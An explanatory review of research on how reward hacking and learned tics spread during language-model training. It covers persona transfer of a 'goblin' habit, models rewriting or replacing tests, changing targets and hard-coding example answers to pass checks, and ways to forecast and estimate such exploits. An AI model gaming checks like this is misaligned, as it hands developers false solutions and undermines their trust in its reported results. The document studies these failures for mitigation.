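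*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found in a controlled experiment that the system prompt used in training affects how much a learned habit spreads to other prompts. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Every example mentioned a goblin, and each training run put the same system prompt in front of all its examples. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of responses under that prompt and 39.4 percent under other prompts. With three more distinctive personas, the average rates were 63.8 percent under the training prompt and 0.4 percent under others.

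One tested persona was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training under that sentence, the model's rate of mentioning goblins was 61.9 percentage points lower under other prompts than under the sentence itself. So a habit learned under a nerdy persona doesn't have to spread to other prompts, and something else about ChatGPT's training may have helped the goblins spread.

Earlier training may partly explain the spread. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues first taught the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, it did so in 46.4 percent of responses under the other prompts. Training it again under the distinctive personas raised that to 68.0 percent. Without the first stage, the same persona training had almost no effect on other prompts. If OpenAI's models already used the word a little more than usual by default, the habit reinforced by the Nerdy reward may have spread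 more easily for the same reason.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training under a prompt close to this default changes behaviour under all prompts. To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models on four habits and measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. The further a prompt moved the state, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

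A rewarded exploit can likewise spread to prompts that weren't used in training. In another experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a test that the model could bypass. The system prompt during training was about an expert Python programmer. After training, the model cheated in 49.8 percent of responses under that prompt, 41.8 percent with no system prompt, and 53.6 percent under a prompt that told it not to reward hack.

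Applying a KL penalty only when the model had no system prompt kept cheating at or below 0.2 percent under all the prompts tested, including the programmer prompt, and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao, Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit less likely under every prompt, so training had fewer chances to sample and reinforce it.

### From rollouts to training data

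The goblins also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune a model or its successor on responses the model produced during reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's account, the reward favoured playful responses, some of which contained goblins, so goblins became more common in the rollouts. OpenAI then used some of those rollouts as fine-tuning examples, which made the model even more likely to use the word.

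A model that perfectly imitates a data set in which 1 percent of responses mention goblins will mention them in 1 percent of its own responses, so imitation alone does not make a habit more common. The loop amplifies a habit only if some step favours it. For example, if the selection of training examples keeps responses with goblins at twice the rate of others, the odds of a goblin double each round, and a rate of 0.1 percent rises to about 1.6 percent after four rounds.

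Reused rollouts can also carry a habit from one prompt to another. Suppose Nerdy rollouts make up 5 percent of a data set, and 20 percent of them mention goblins, compared with 0.1 percent of other rollouts. Then about 1.1 percent of all the rollouts mention goblins. If the developers leave out the system prompts, a model that imitates the data will mention goblins in ordinary conversation about 11 times as often as before, even without any new reward. OpenAI does not say whether its examples kept the Nerdy prompt.

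OpenAI searched the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be tics as well, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This helps explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though OpenAI never offered the model with the Nerdy personality. After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, but GPT-5.5 then mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that produced the most goblins, but it did not undo what the models had already learned under other prompts. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI instructed the model in Codex not to mention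 such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

### What the goblin figures leave open

The text of OpenAI's account gives relative increases but no absolute rates. The Nerdy shares do put a ceiling on the rate for the other personalities. If OpenAI counted each response at most once, they mentioned goblins in at most about 1.3 percent of responses on average, and the rate would be that high only if every Nerdy response mentioned goblins too. One user, pants2, wrote in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that creatures seemed to come up in over half of conversations. A conversation contains several responses, though, and people who complain about a habit have probably seen more of it than most.

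A small test can easily miss a habit that appears in about 1 percent of responses. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from just before OpenAI published its explanation, describes asking several GPT models a few short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. It also never chose "goblin" as its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", though GPT-5.2 did so eight times out of ten. The post treats these results as evidence that training with human feedback had not caused the habit, but ten responses have a 90 percent chance of missing a habit with a rate of 1 percent, and asking for a favourite word is a poor test of how often a model uses goblins as metaphors. The post also quotes Arena, a chatbot comparison service that had found the trend in its much larger traffic.

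OpenAI doesn't say how much of the habit came from each route. The rates it tracked during training are evidence for direct transfer between prompts, and the creatures in GPT-5.5's supervised data are evidence for the reuse of rollouts. Both may have affected GPT-5.5. Separating them would take at least two more training runs, one with the Nerdy reward but no creatures in the supervised data, and one with the creatures but no Nerdy reward.

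### A task with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, ran a comparison of this kind on a task small enough to check every answer exactly. The task is based on the arithmetic game Countdown, where players combine numbers to reach a target. A model might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for its answer, and a second file with the test, and must return both.

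The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer reaches the original target with the original numbers. Khalifa and colleagues trained the model on the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. They used the true reward only for measurement, to identify which passing responses were cheats.

The example has a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10, but two of the trained models failed to find it. One replaced the test with a version that passed any answer. The other changed the target from 57 to 175, a number it could reach.

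Khalifa and colleagues first used GRPO to train eight open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters without demonstrations. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated in about 60 percent of its responses. The other six models got better at the arithmetic instead.

Six failures out of eight are strong evidence against the idea that training always uncovers rare exploits, particularly since this one was easy to reach. The prompt showed the models the test, asked for an edited copy and told them they would be rewarded only if it passed. Each run drew up to about 160,000 rollouts, enough to include around 16 examples of a behaviour with a constant rate of 1 in 10,000.

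The six models may never have sampled a cheat, or they may have sampled a few that did not become common. Getting better at solving the tasks honestly would have made the second outcome more likely, because a cheat gains little advantage in a group where most honest answers also pass. Counting the cheats in the early batches would show which happened.

### A few cheats among the demonstrations

For the next experiment, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini model to use as demonstrations. Following common practice, they kept only the solutions that passed the test. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, for example by rewriting the test, and those solutions passed too. About 1.2 percent of the 15,599 remaining demonstrations, or roughly 187, were cheats.

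After supervised fine-tuning on this data, the models still cheated at a rate close to zero, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate sharply in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated without demonstrations, reached peaks of 80 to 90 percent during training. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3 percent of responses when it always chose its most likely token and 85.0 percent when it sampled at temperature 1.

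Training can reinforce a behaviour even when its rate is close to zero. If a model cheats as often as its demonstrations do, a batch of 256 rollouts contains about three cheats on average and has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. The keyword experiment suggests that a behaviour that starts at 1 percent becomes common much sooner than one that starts at 0.1 percent. The demonstrations also taught the models to cheat on problems they couldn't solve, where a cheat gains the largest advantage.

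To test whether the cheats were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the demonstrations and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. So supervised fine-tuning alone did not cause the problem, at least for this model.

The demonstrations may also have determined which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its exploit without demonstrations, always changed the target instead. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

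After the same demonstrations, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated in fewer than 20 percent of responses, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero. To test whether the smaller models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues trained three of them on data sets of 2,000 demonstrations with different shares of cheats, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Model | Cheating after 5% cheats | Cheating after 10% or 20% cheats |
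|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

In all three models, cheating spread later when 5 percent of the demonstrations were cheats than when the share was higher. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how soon cheating spread. A set with 20 percent cheats needs 400 of them, more than twice the number in the original data, so Khalifa and colleagues must have repeated some or obtained others. The cheats in the sets with higher shares may therefore be less varied than their number suggests.

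The number of cheats alone does not explain the results. Llama-3.2-3B saw about 187 cheats among 15,599 demonstrations and its cheating rate stayed below 20 percent, but the rate reached about 80 percent after it saw only 100 among 2,000. The larger set also contained far more honest solutions, which would have made the model better at the task and reduced the advantage of cheating. The pattern is even clearer in Qwen2.5-3B, which cheated in about 60 percent of responses with no demonstrations, but only about 19 percent after a set in which 95 percent of the demonstrations were honest.

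### A harmless word and a false solution

A response with a goblin metaphor in it usually still answers the question, but a model that rewrites a test does so instead of solving the problem. As cheating spread in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, their true reward fell, which means they stopped solving problems they had been able to solve.

The goblins and the cheats entered training in much the same way. A score that favoured the behaviour, or at least allowed it, let examples into the supervised data, so later training started from a higher rate of the behaviour. For Countdown-Code, the run with clean demonstrations is good evidence that this happened. For the goblins, we can only infer it from the words that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's data, because OpenAI published no run without them.

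The goblins were easier to remove from the data than the cheats. Once OpenAI knew about the goblins, it could find most of them by searching for creature words, though someone still had to check the context, as with the frogs. The cheats in Countdown-Code contained no telltale word, and they had already passed the filter meant to remove bad solutions. Khalifa and colleagues could remove them because the true reward is easy to compute in this task, but developers of larger systems often have only the proxy.

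## A coding model that writes its own passing tests

In Countdown-Code, the prompt included the test and an instruction to return a copy of it, which made the exploit obvious. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment with a less obvious loophole. The prompt names the function that runs the tests but doesn't show it or suggest writing one, yet Qwen3-4B learned to write that function.

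### The run_tests() loophole

Each task is a medium or hard programming problem from the practice website LeetCode. The prompt includes a description of the problem, some starter code, and a statement that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The environment's version of this function checks the solution against the real test cases. If the response also defines run_tests(), the new definition replaces the original, and the solution only has to pass whatever checks the model wrote.

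A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests. A correct solution and a wrong solution with a rigged test both earn 3.5 points, so the reward doesn't favour the exploit over honest work. An ordinary wrong solution that compiles earns 0.5. Wong and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model on examples of the exploit, and the prompt's only hint was the function's name.

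The researchers label each response by running both the real tests and the model's own. A response that fails the real tests but passes its own is a hack, and one that fails both is an attempted hack. A third label covers correct solutions that also replace the test. Some of the model's rigged test functions did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and some checked for the wrong answers that the model's own solution produced.

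In an earlier version of this environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of responses before training. GRPO sampled 256 responses per step, 16 for each of 16 problems, so at that rate an attempt would have appeared about once every four steps. Hacking took over after about 80 to 100 steps. By then, the initial rate would have produced about 20 attempts, roughly as many as the keyword experiment would have produced for "Tuesday" over its whole run. In the newer version, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in hacking.

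The unlikely choice probably comes at the end of the solution, where a response would normally stop but the exploit requires the model to start another function. That function also has to let the solution pass. In the empty-answer exploit, the unlikely choice was to stop where a response would normally continue.

### Attempts that fail

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that this last condition can matter a great deal. They used the same rewards and a similar loophole to train two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Both often tried to replace the test function from the first step, but most of these attempts earned nothing extra because the models had written real checks that their own solutions failed.

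After about 10 steps, the models went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they started replacing the test function again, this time with print statements that could not fail. Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9 percent of test responses and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9 percent. Without access to the test function, the trained Phi-4-mini solved 1.2 percent of the problems, compared with 15.2 percent for a version trained without the loophole.

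So the exploit's initial rate depends on what the researcher counts. Attempts to replace the test were common from the start, while the version that worked reliably seems to have been much rarer. The rare-response explanation fits that version, but a researcher who counted every attempt would have concluded that the exploit was common and strangely slow to spread.

### Forecasting onset with a simulator

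In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) asked whether developers could predict the onset of hacking before a training run. They collected 325 runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 training recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the choice and order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate.

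Of the runs, 305 used the run_tests() loophole and the other 20 used one called LAZY, in which a response earns full reward if it passes the few example tests printed in the problem. A model can exploit this by writing the example answers directly into its code. The LAZY prompt does push the model towards this exploit, since it includes instructions to write the "most minimalist" code and to pass the examples.

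The simulator, SimHack, stores three probabilities for each problem instead of running a language model: the probability of a correct solution, of a hack, and of anything else. At each simulated step, it takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws rollouts for each from a multinomial distribution, which is like rolling a weighted three-sided die once per rollout. If a problem's probabilities are 18 percent correct, 2 percent hack and 80 percent other, 16 rollouts have a 28 percent chance of including at least one hack.

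SimHack then updates the probabilities of correct solutions and hacks on every problem, including those it didn't sample. It does this with logits, here the log-odds of each behaviour relative to "other". For each logit, it stores an offset, which is the total change since training began, and updates it as follows:

new offset = (1 + ηA) × old offset + ηb.

The step size η follows the recipe's learning rate. The multiplicative part, A, strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. All offsets start at zero, so only the additive part, b, can start a change. A and b both depend on the sampled rollouts and their advantages. In the example above, adding 1 to the hack logit raises the chance of a hack from 2 percent to about 5.3 percent. The full simulator also smooths the updates over time.

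Deng and colleagues fitted A and b to 10 runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the larger model 100 times each and compared the results with 10 real runs per recipe. SimHack's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean SimHack put the recipes in the right order.

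For comparison, they used five of each recipe's real runs to predict the median of the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The average error was 23.5 percent, and the rank correlation was 0.67.

| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
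| Most hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |

The right-hand column shows how much onset varies when developers repeat the same recipe. When the most hack-prone problems came last, onset in one set of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 44.5 percent on average, so a single run is a poor predictor of when the next will start to hack. The two zeros probably arise because most runs with the lower learning rate never reached onset, and the final step counts as the onset for those runs. Leaving out that recipe raises the average errors to 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

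The comparison somewhat favors SimHack. If five of the ten real runs have late onsets, the other five tend to have early ones, so the two halves differ from each other by about twice as much as either differs from the average of all ten. A forecast of that average would have roughly half the error of a forecast from five real runs, which is about what SimHack achieved. That is still impressive for a simulator fitted to a model less than a sixth of the size.

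SimHack was barely better than the five real runs at predicting unusually early onsets. Its average loss in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset was 7.9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the real runs. A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over needs to know this step more than the median.

Reusing the simulator takes little compute. The 10 reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. But the simulator also needs the initial probabilities for every problem. Deng and colleagues estimated these from 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million responses in total, which is about 20 times as many as an average training run of the larger model drew.

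### Why a higher initial rate may not bring earlier onset

In the keyword experiment, rarer words generally took longer to spread. But Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The two results are compatible because Li varied only the rewarded word, keeping the model, prompt and settings the same and giving every story with the word the same bonus. Different starting models also differ in how well they can solve the problems honestly, which affects how much they gain from hacking.

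The definition of a hack may also contribute. Deng and colleagues count a response as a hack if its test function is harmful, even if the response fails and earns only 0.5 points. Suppose one model hacks in 5 percent of responses and 2 percent of those hacks pass, while another hacks in 0.5 percent of responses and 90 percent of those hacks pass. The second model hacks a tenth as often but produces 4.5 times as many passing hacks.

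The definition of hacking also includes some correct solutions. A test function counts as harmful if it is strictly weaker than the real tests, which typically include dozens of cases. A response that solves the problem and adds two quick checks could therefore count as hacking. Such responses would raise the initial hacking rate without showing that the model was close to cheating.

Runs from the same starting model had the same initial rate, but onset still varied widely with the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. The initial rate matters when everything else is equal, but a developer can't predict onset from it alone.

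### A rare exploit overtakes a common mistake

The LAZY runs provide better evidence that training can favour a rare response. Wrong solutions that pass the example tests are either genuine attempts at an algorithm that happen to work on the examples, or code with the example answers written into it. Deng and colleagues report that the failed algorithms were relatively common among responses that passed only the examples and that clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated training.

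A likely reason is that hard-coded answers pass the examples on nearly every problem, while a faulty algorithm passes on some and fails on others. Suppose genuine attempts pass 40 percent of the time and hard-coded answers always pass. In a group of 16 with one hard-coded response, about seven responses pass. The hard-coded response has an advantage of about 1.1, while the genuine attempts average slightly below zero because their failures slightly outweigh their successes. Training therefore makes hard-coding more common and genuine attempts less common, even though most of the rewarded responses are genuine attempts.

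### More rollouts per problem

Hacking also began earlier when the model wrote more responses to each problem. Deng and colleagues tested up to 64 responses instead of the usual 16, and suggest that more responses make a rare hack more likely to appear and be reinforced by training. If 0.09 percent of responses are hacks, a group of 16 has a 1.4 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 5.6 percent chance.

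The effect on training should be smaller than this fourfold difference. If a hack is the only response in its group to pass, its advantage is about 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. But it is one response in 64 rather than one in 16, so it contributes only about half as much to the larger group's average update. Groups with a hack are four times as common at the larger size, so the expected push towards hacking in each training step is roughly twice as large.

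Each step also uses four times as many rollouts, so the push per rollout is halved. By this estimate, with larger groups hacking starts after fewer steps but more total rollouts. A developer with a fixed number of rollouts might therefore see less hacking with larger groups, even though the graph by training step suggests the opposite.

### Easier problems and easy-first ordering

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of 992 problems. Its initial success rate was 20 percent on the standard, hard set, 38 percent on the medium set and 49 percent on the easy set. All ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Hacking began about 70 steps later on average with easy problems than with hard ones.

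When Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rates hardly changed, so the easy problems had not merely delayed hacking in the four runs that had avoided it.

Failed attempts at replacing the test may explain why some runs don't end up reward hacking. Suppose the model's first test functions let its solution pass 30 percent of the time. On the hard set, honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time, so training makes replacing the test more common. On the easy set, honest attempts pass 49 percent of the time, so training makes replacing the test rarer. A test function that always passes would beat honest attempts on either set, but on the easy set the model has to find one before training stops it from replacing the test, so the outcome would depend heavily on luck.

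Wu and Tang's results fit this account. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B returned to hacking. Wu and Tang then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. They tried limits from 50 down to 10, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. Because the problems stayed the same, this is good evidence that a shortage of honest reward drives hacking.

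In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues found that the two models that learned to cheat without demonstrations also began cheating as their true reward levelled off. This timing alone doesn't show which caused the other, since a model that already cheats gains less reward by getting better at the real task.

Partial credit is another way to reward honest work. Wong and colleagues tried giving points for each test case passed, which reduced the advantage of the first 50 hacks. Hacking took hold slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the model eventually hacked about as much.

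Deng and colleagues, however, found that hacking began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than it did with many other orders. Wong and colleagues saw a benefit from easy problems, but they had replaced hard problems with easier ones, which kept honest successes common throughout training. Deng and colleagues changed only the order of a fixed set, so the hard problems still came later. They suggest that hacks then had little competition from honest solutions, because the model rarely solved those problems honestly.

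Training reinforces a successful hack most strongly in groups where few honest responses succeed, which is more likely on hard problems. Mixing easy and hard problems spreads these groups across training, while putting easy problems first concentrates them late in training. After a few of these groups, the model hacks more often, so hacks appear in more of the groups that follow.

The way Deng and colleagues measure onset may exaggerate the effect. They calculate the hacking rate at each step from the problems used at that step, and models may hack more on hard problems than on easy ones. A step with only hard problems could therefore cross the 50 percent mark before the model hacks in half of its responses to the whole set. Testing the model on the same mixed set throughout training would separate changes in the model from differences in problem difficulty.

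A better order can delay hacking. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand, used SimHack to pick the four most promising, and tested them in real training. On average, hacking took over 96.6 percent later than with four baseline orders. Just before that point, the share of correct solutions without hacking was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

The average doesn't show how much of the delay was due to the simulator, because people had already designed the orders to delay hacking, and some baselines started with the easiest or most hack-prone problems. Testing some hand-designed orders that SimHack had rejected would show whether its choices mattered. But across all eight orders, the correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79, so the simulator was at least good at ranking them.

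### How hacking spreads from one problem to another

A model has one set of parameters for all problems, so reinforcing a hack on one problem can make it more likely on others. *Wrong the Same Way* examined this in a model with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single-digit numbers. On each of the 64 problems, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs, the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others, it was the same for many problems.

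The mathematics is simple if the model is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every problem and the problems affect one another equally. Let u be the share of problems that accept that answer and V the share of all responses that pass. Where the verifier accepts the answer, it scores 1 − V above average, and where the verifier rejects it, it scores V below average. The overall push is then

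u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V.

The wrong answer therefore becomes more common if the share of problems that accept it exceeds the model's pass rate. An answer that works on 30 percent of problems spreads while the model passes 20 percent of the time, but becomes rarer once the model passes 40 percent. This also helps explain why difficulty matters, since a lower pass rate allows exploits that work on fewer problems to spread.

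Before GRPO training, about 13 percent of the tiny model's accepted answers were wrong. Training lowered this share to about 3 percent when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and raised it to about 79 percent when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. In a similar experiment that calculated each update exactly instead of sampling answers, giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer. However, the formula leaves out other influences of about the same size, and larger training steps could make even a wrong answer that worked on only one problem more common.

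A rigged run_tests() can work on every problem, so this theory predicts it will spread easily. Ways of exploiting gaps in a single problem's tests should spread much less. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small coding models on short Python exercises, using either the original tests or a harder set. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, the weaker original tests did not lead to more rewarded wrong programs on individual tasks. This fits the theory, but nobody has measured how many of those tasks accepted the same kind of mistake.

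SimHack can estimate which problems spread hacking most by ranking them on the additive part of its update. In the LAZY runs, the top three all had responses with hard-coded answers or crude shortcuts. One response to a grid-colouring problem returned the right numbers for the three examples and zero for everything else. Removing the highest-ranked problems and training again would show whether they spread hacking.

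Hacking can also spread when successful hacks earn no reward. In another experiment, Wong and colleagues used exact labels to remove every successful hack from the training data, yet hacking still took over in four of ten runs. Correct solutions that also replaced the test stayed in the data and earned full reward. GRPO reinforces every token in a rewarded response, so it reinforced replacing the test along with writing the correct code. The model could then replace the test on problems it couldn't solve.

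A hack can carry over from one task to the next without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had AI agents play ten games of Wordle in a row. The agents had a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the answer. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two of the five models never used it in this set-up.

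### How far the results extend

All the models trained in these coding experiments were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The Wong and Deng teams also had Qwen3 answer without reasoning first. A larger model might solve more of the problems honestly, but it might also write a working test function on its first attempt. Predictions from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters don't show which effect would be larger in a model hundreds of times that size.

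The researchers also knew about the loopholes in advance and could check every response against the real tests. Developers often have neither advantage. Penalizing the hacks that a detector flags during training can fail, because the model may learn to hack in ways the detector misses.

SimHack is also limited to predicting the behaviours in its categories. It updates its probabilities using rewards for correct solutions and known hacks, but ignores rewards for anything labelled "other". If a model found a new exploit that was labelled "other", the exploit would never spread in the simulation, however much reward it earned. The three categories do not distinguish a test function that fails from one that always passes, although this difference determined when Wu and Tang's models began to hack successfully. To forecast a new exploit, developers would need to estimate its probability before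 it appears in any reference run.

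## Estimating an exploit's probability before it appears

To forecast hacking, SimHack needs the initial probability of every known hack, which Deng and colleagues estimated from about a million responses. Counting works for hacks that appear a few times in every 10,000 responses, but for rarer hacks, a developer needs a way to estimate the probability before one appears.

### What zero observations prove

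Suppose a developer samples n responses and finds no exploits. If the true exploit rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n.

For 10,000 clean responses, the bound is 0.03 percent. At that rate, a training run with 5.3 million rollouts, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would contain about 1,600 exploits even if training never reinforced them. The developer would need about 16 million clean responses, three times as many as the run contains, to show that the run would average fewer than one exploit. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the developer can't tell from the sample.

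Counting only a handful of exploits in n samples gives a rough estimate of their probability p. The typical relative error is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10 percent takes about 100/p samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of samples needed at about 100 billion for an event with a probability of one in a billion.

### What a known rate can predict

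In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw in a judge a model would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that can fool judges, such as a lone opening brace or "Thought process:". Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses to mathematics problems, so no exploit was likely to take hold in training runs as short as theirs.

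They therefore raised the rates artificially. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, replaced some of them with the worthless ones, and then trained it with GRPO against several judges. Before each run, they calculated every pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at first:

exposure = responses per step × pattern's rate × share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

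With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4 percent of responses and fools the judge 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 6. A pattern that appears in 1 percent of responses and fools the judge 90 percent of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The first should therefore spread sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in each of those 12 the first to take hold was the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right one in 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking them by the model's own rate alone would have done so in 2. The time before the exploit took hold was roughly proportional to 1/exposure, which matches the 1/p law expected of GRPO as long as most groups contain at most one example of the exploit.

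In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. In three further runs with only two planted patterns, the second had an initial exposure of 0.89 to 1.46 but still replaced the first by step 300. It spread only after the first had taken hold, and the judge accepted it more often than the first. At the model's natural rates, all 14 kinds together would have had an exposure below 0.03, even if the judge accepted every one. If the same relationship held at such low exposures, the first exploit might take on the order of 20,000 steps.

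As in the coding experiments, even an exploit's exact rate would not be enough to predict whether it would become common. Exploits became common only on hard problems. On easy problems, where the judge already accepted most answers, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 stayed rare.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by drawing from a second model, called the proposal, that produces the event more often. It then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the original model's probability of response x and q(x) is the proposal's, then

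estimate = average of E(x) × p(x)/q(x) over samples from the proposal,

where E(x) is 1 if the response is an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model writes a certain exploit once in a million responses and the proposal writes it 10 percent of the time. Each exploit then has a weight of 0.00001. A hundred samples from the proposal contain about ten exploits, and the estimate is 10 × 0.00001/100, or one in a million. Counting would have taken millions of samples.

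The method fails if the proposal rarely samples the version of the exploit that the original model is most likely to produce. Suppose the original model reaches an exploit by a plain route with probability 1 in 10,000 and by an elaborate route with probability 1 in 100 million. The proposal takes the elaborate route half the time and the plain route once in a million samples. A thousand samples from the proposal will almost certainly include no exploits by the plain route, so the estimate will come out near 1 in 100 million, 10,000 times too low.

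About once in a thousand attempts, the sample would include a plain exploit with a weight of 100, and the estimate would jump to 10 percent. The average over many repetitions is therefore correct, but nearly every individual estimate is far too low. The samples don't reveal this error, because the weights look consistent until a plain exploit appears.

### A test on coding exploits

In *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026), EleutherAI applied importance sampling to GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers generated coding problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a checker that one type could fool and a prompt that gave enough detail to carry out the exploit. One checker counted the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a passed test, and another skipped all its tests if the code contained a particular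 phrase. The researchers counted a response as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker but failed a secure one.

The researchers discarded two exploit types and fine-tuned the model on examples of 14 others. At several checkpoints, they measured how often the model used the remaining ten, which it had not seen in training, usually by sampling 64 responses per problem. They could then compare these rates with the estimates.

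For the proposal, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, to give exploits of the ten test types with no reasoning in between. When they then let the donor reason, it still produced exploits about 34 percent of the time, and its reasoning generally showed that it meant to. They cut off the first few words of that reasoning, placed them at the start of the original model's reasoning, and let the original model finish. The estimate for one type of exploit is

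(1/|T|) Σₜ (1/mₜ) Σᵢ E(xᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

T is the set of problems with that type of exploit, and mₜ is the number of attempts at problem t. For attempt i, yᵢ is the borrowed opening and xᵢ is the original model's completion. E(xᵢ) is 1 if the completion is an exploit and 0 otherwise. p(yᵢ) and q(yᵢ) are the probabilities that the original model and the donor, respectively, would write that opening. The inner sum averages over attempts at one problem, and the outer sum averages over problems. Only the opening needs a correction, because the original model writes everything after it.

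At the first checkpoint, a typical five-word opening from the donor had a probability of about 1 in 7 million under the original model. If the donor wrote it once in a thousand attempts, its weight would be about 0.00014. One exploit with that weight among 10,000 attempts would add only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to the estimate.

The donor's openings were still better than the alternatives. After five words from the donor, the original model produced exploits 4.1 percent of the time. Five words written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits 0.5 percent of the time, and the original model was typically about 400,000 times less likely to write them. Extending the donor's openings to 100 words raised the exploit rate to 18.6 percent, but each extra word makes the weights more variable.

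| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
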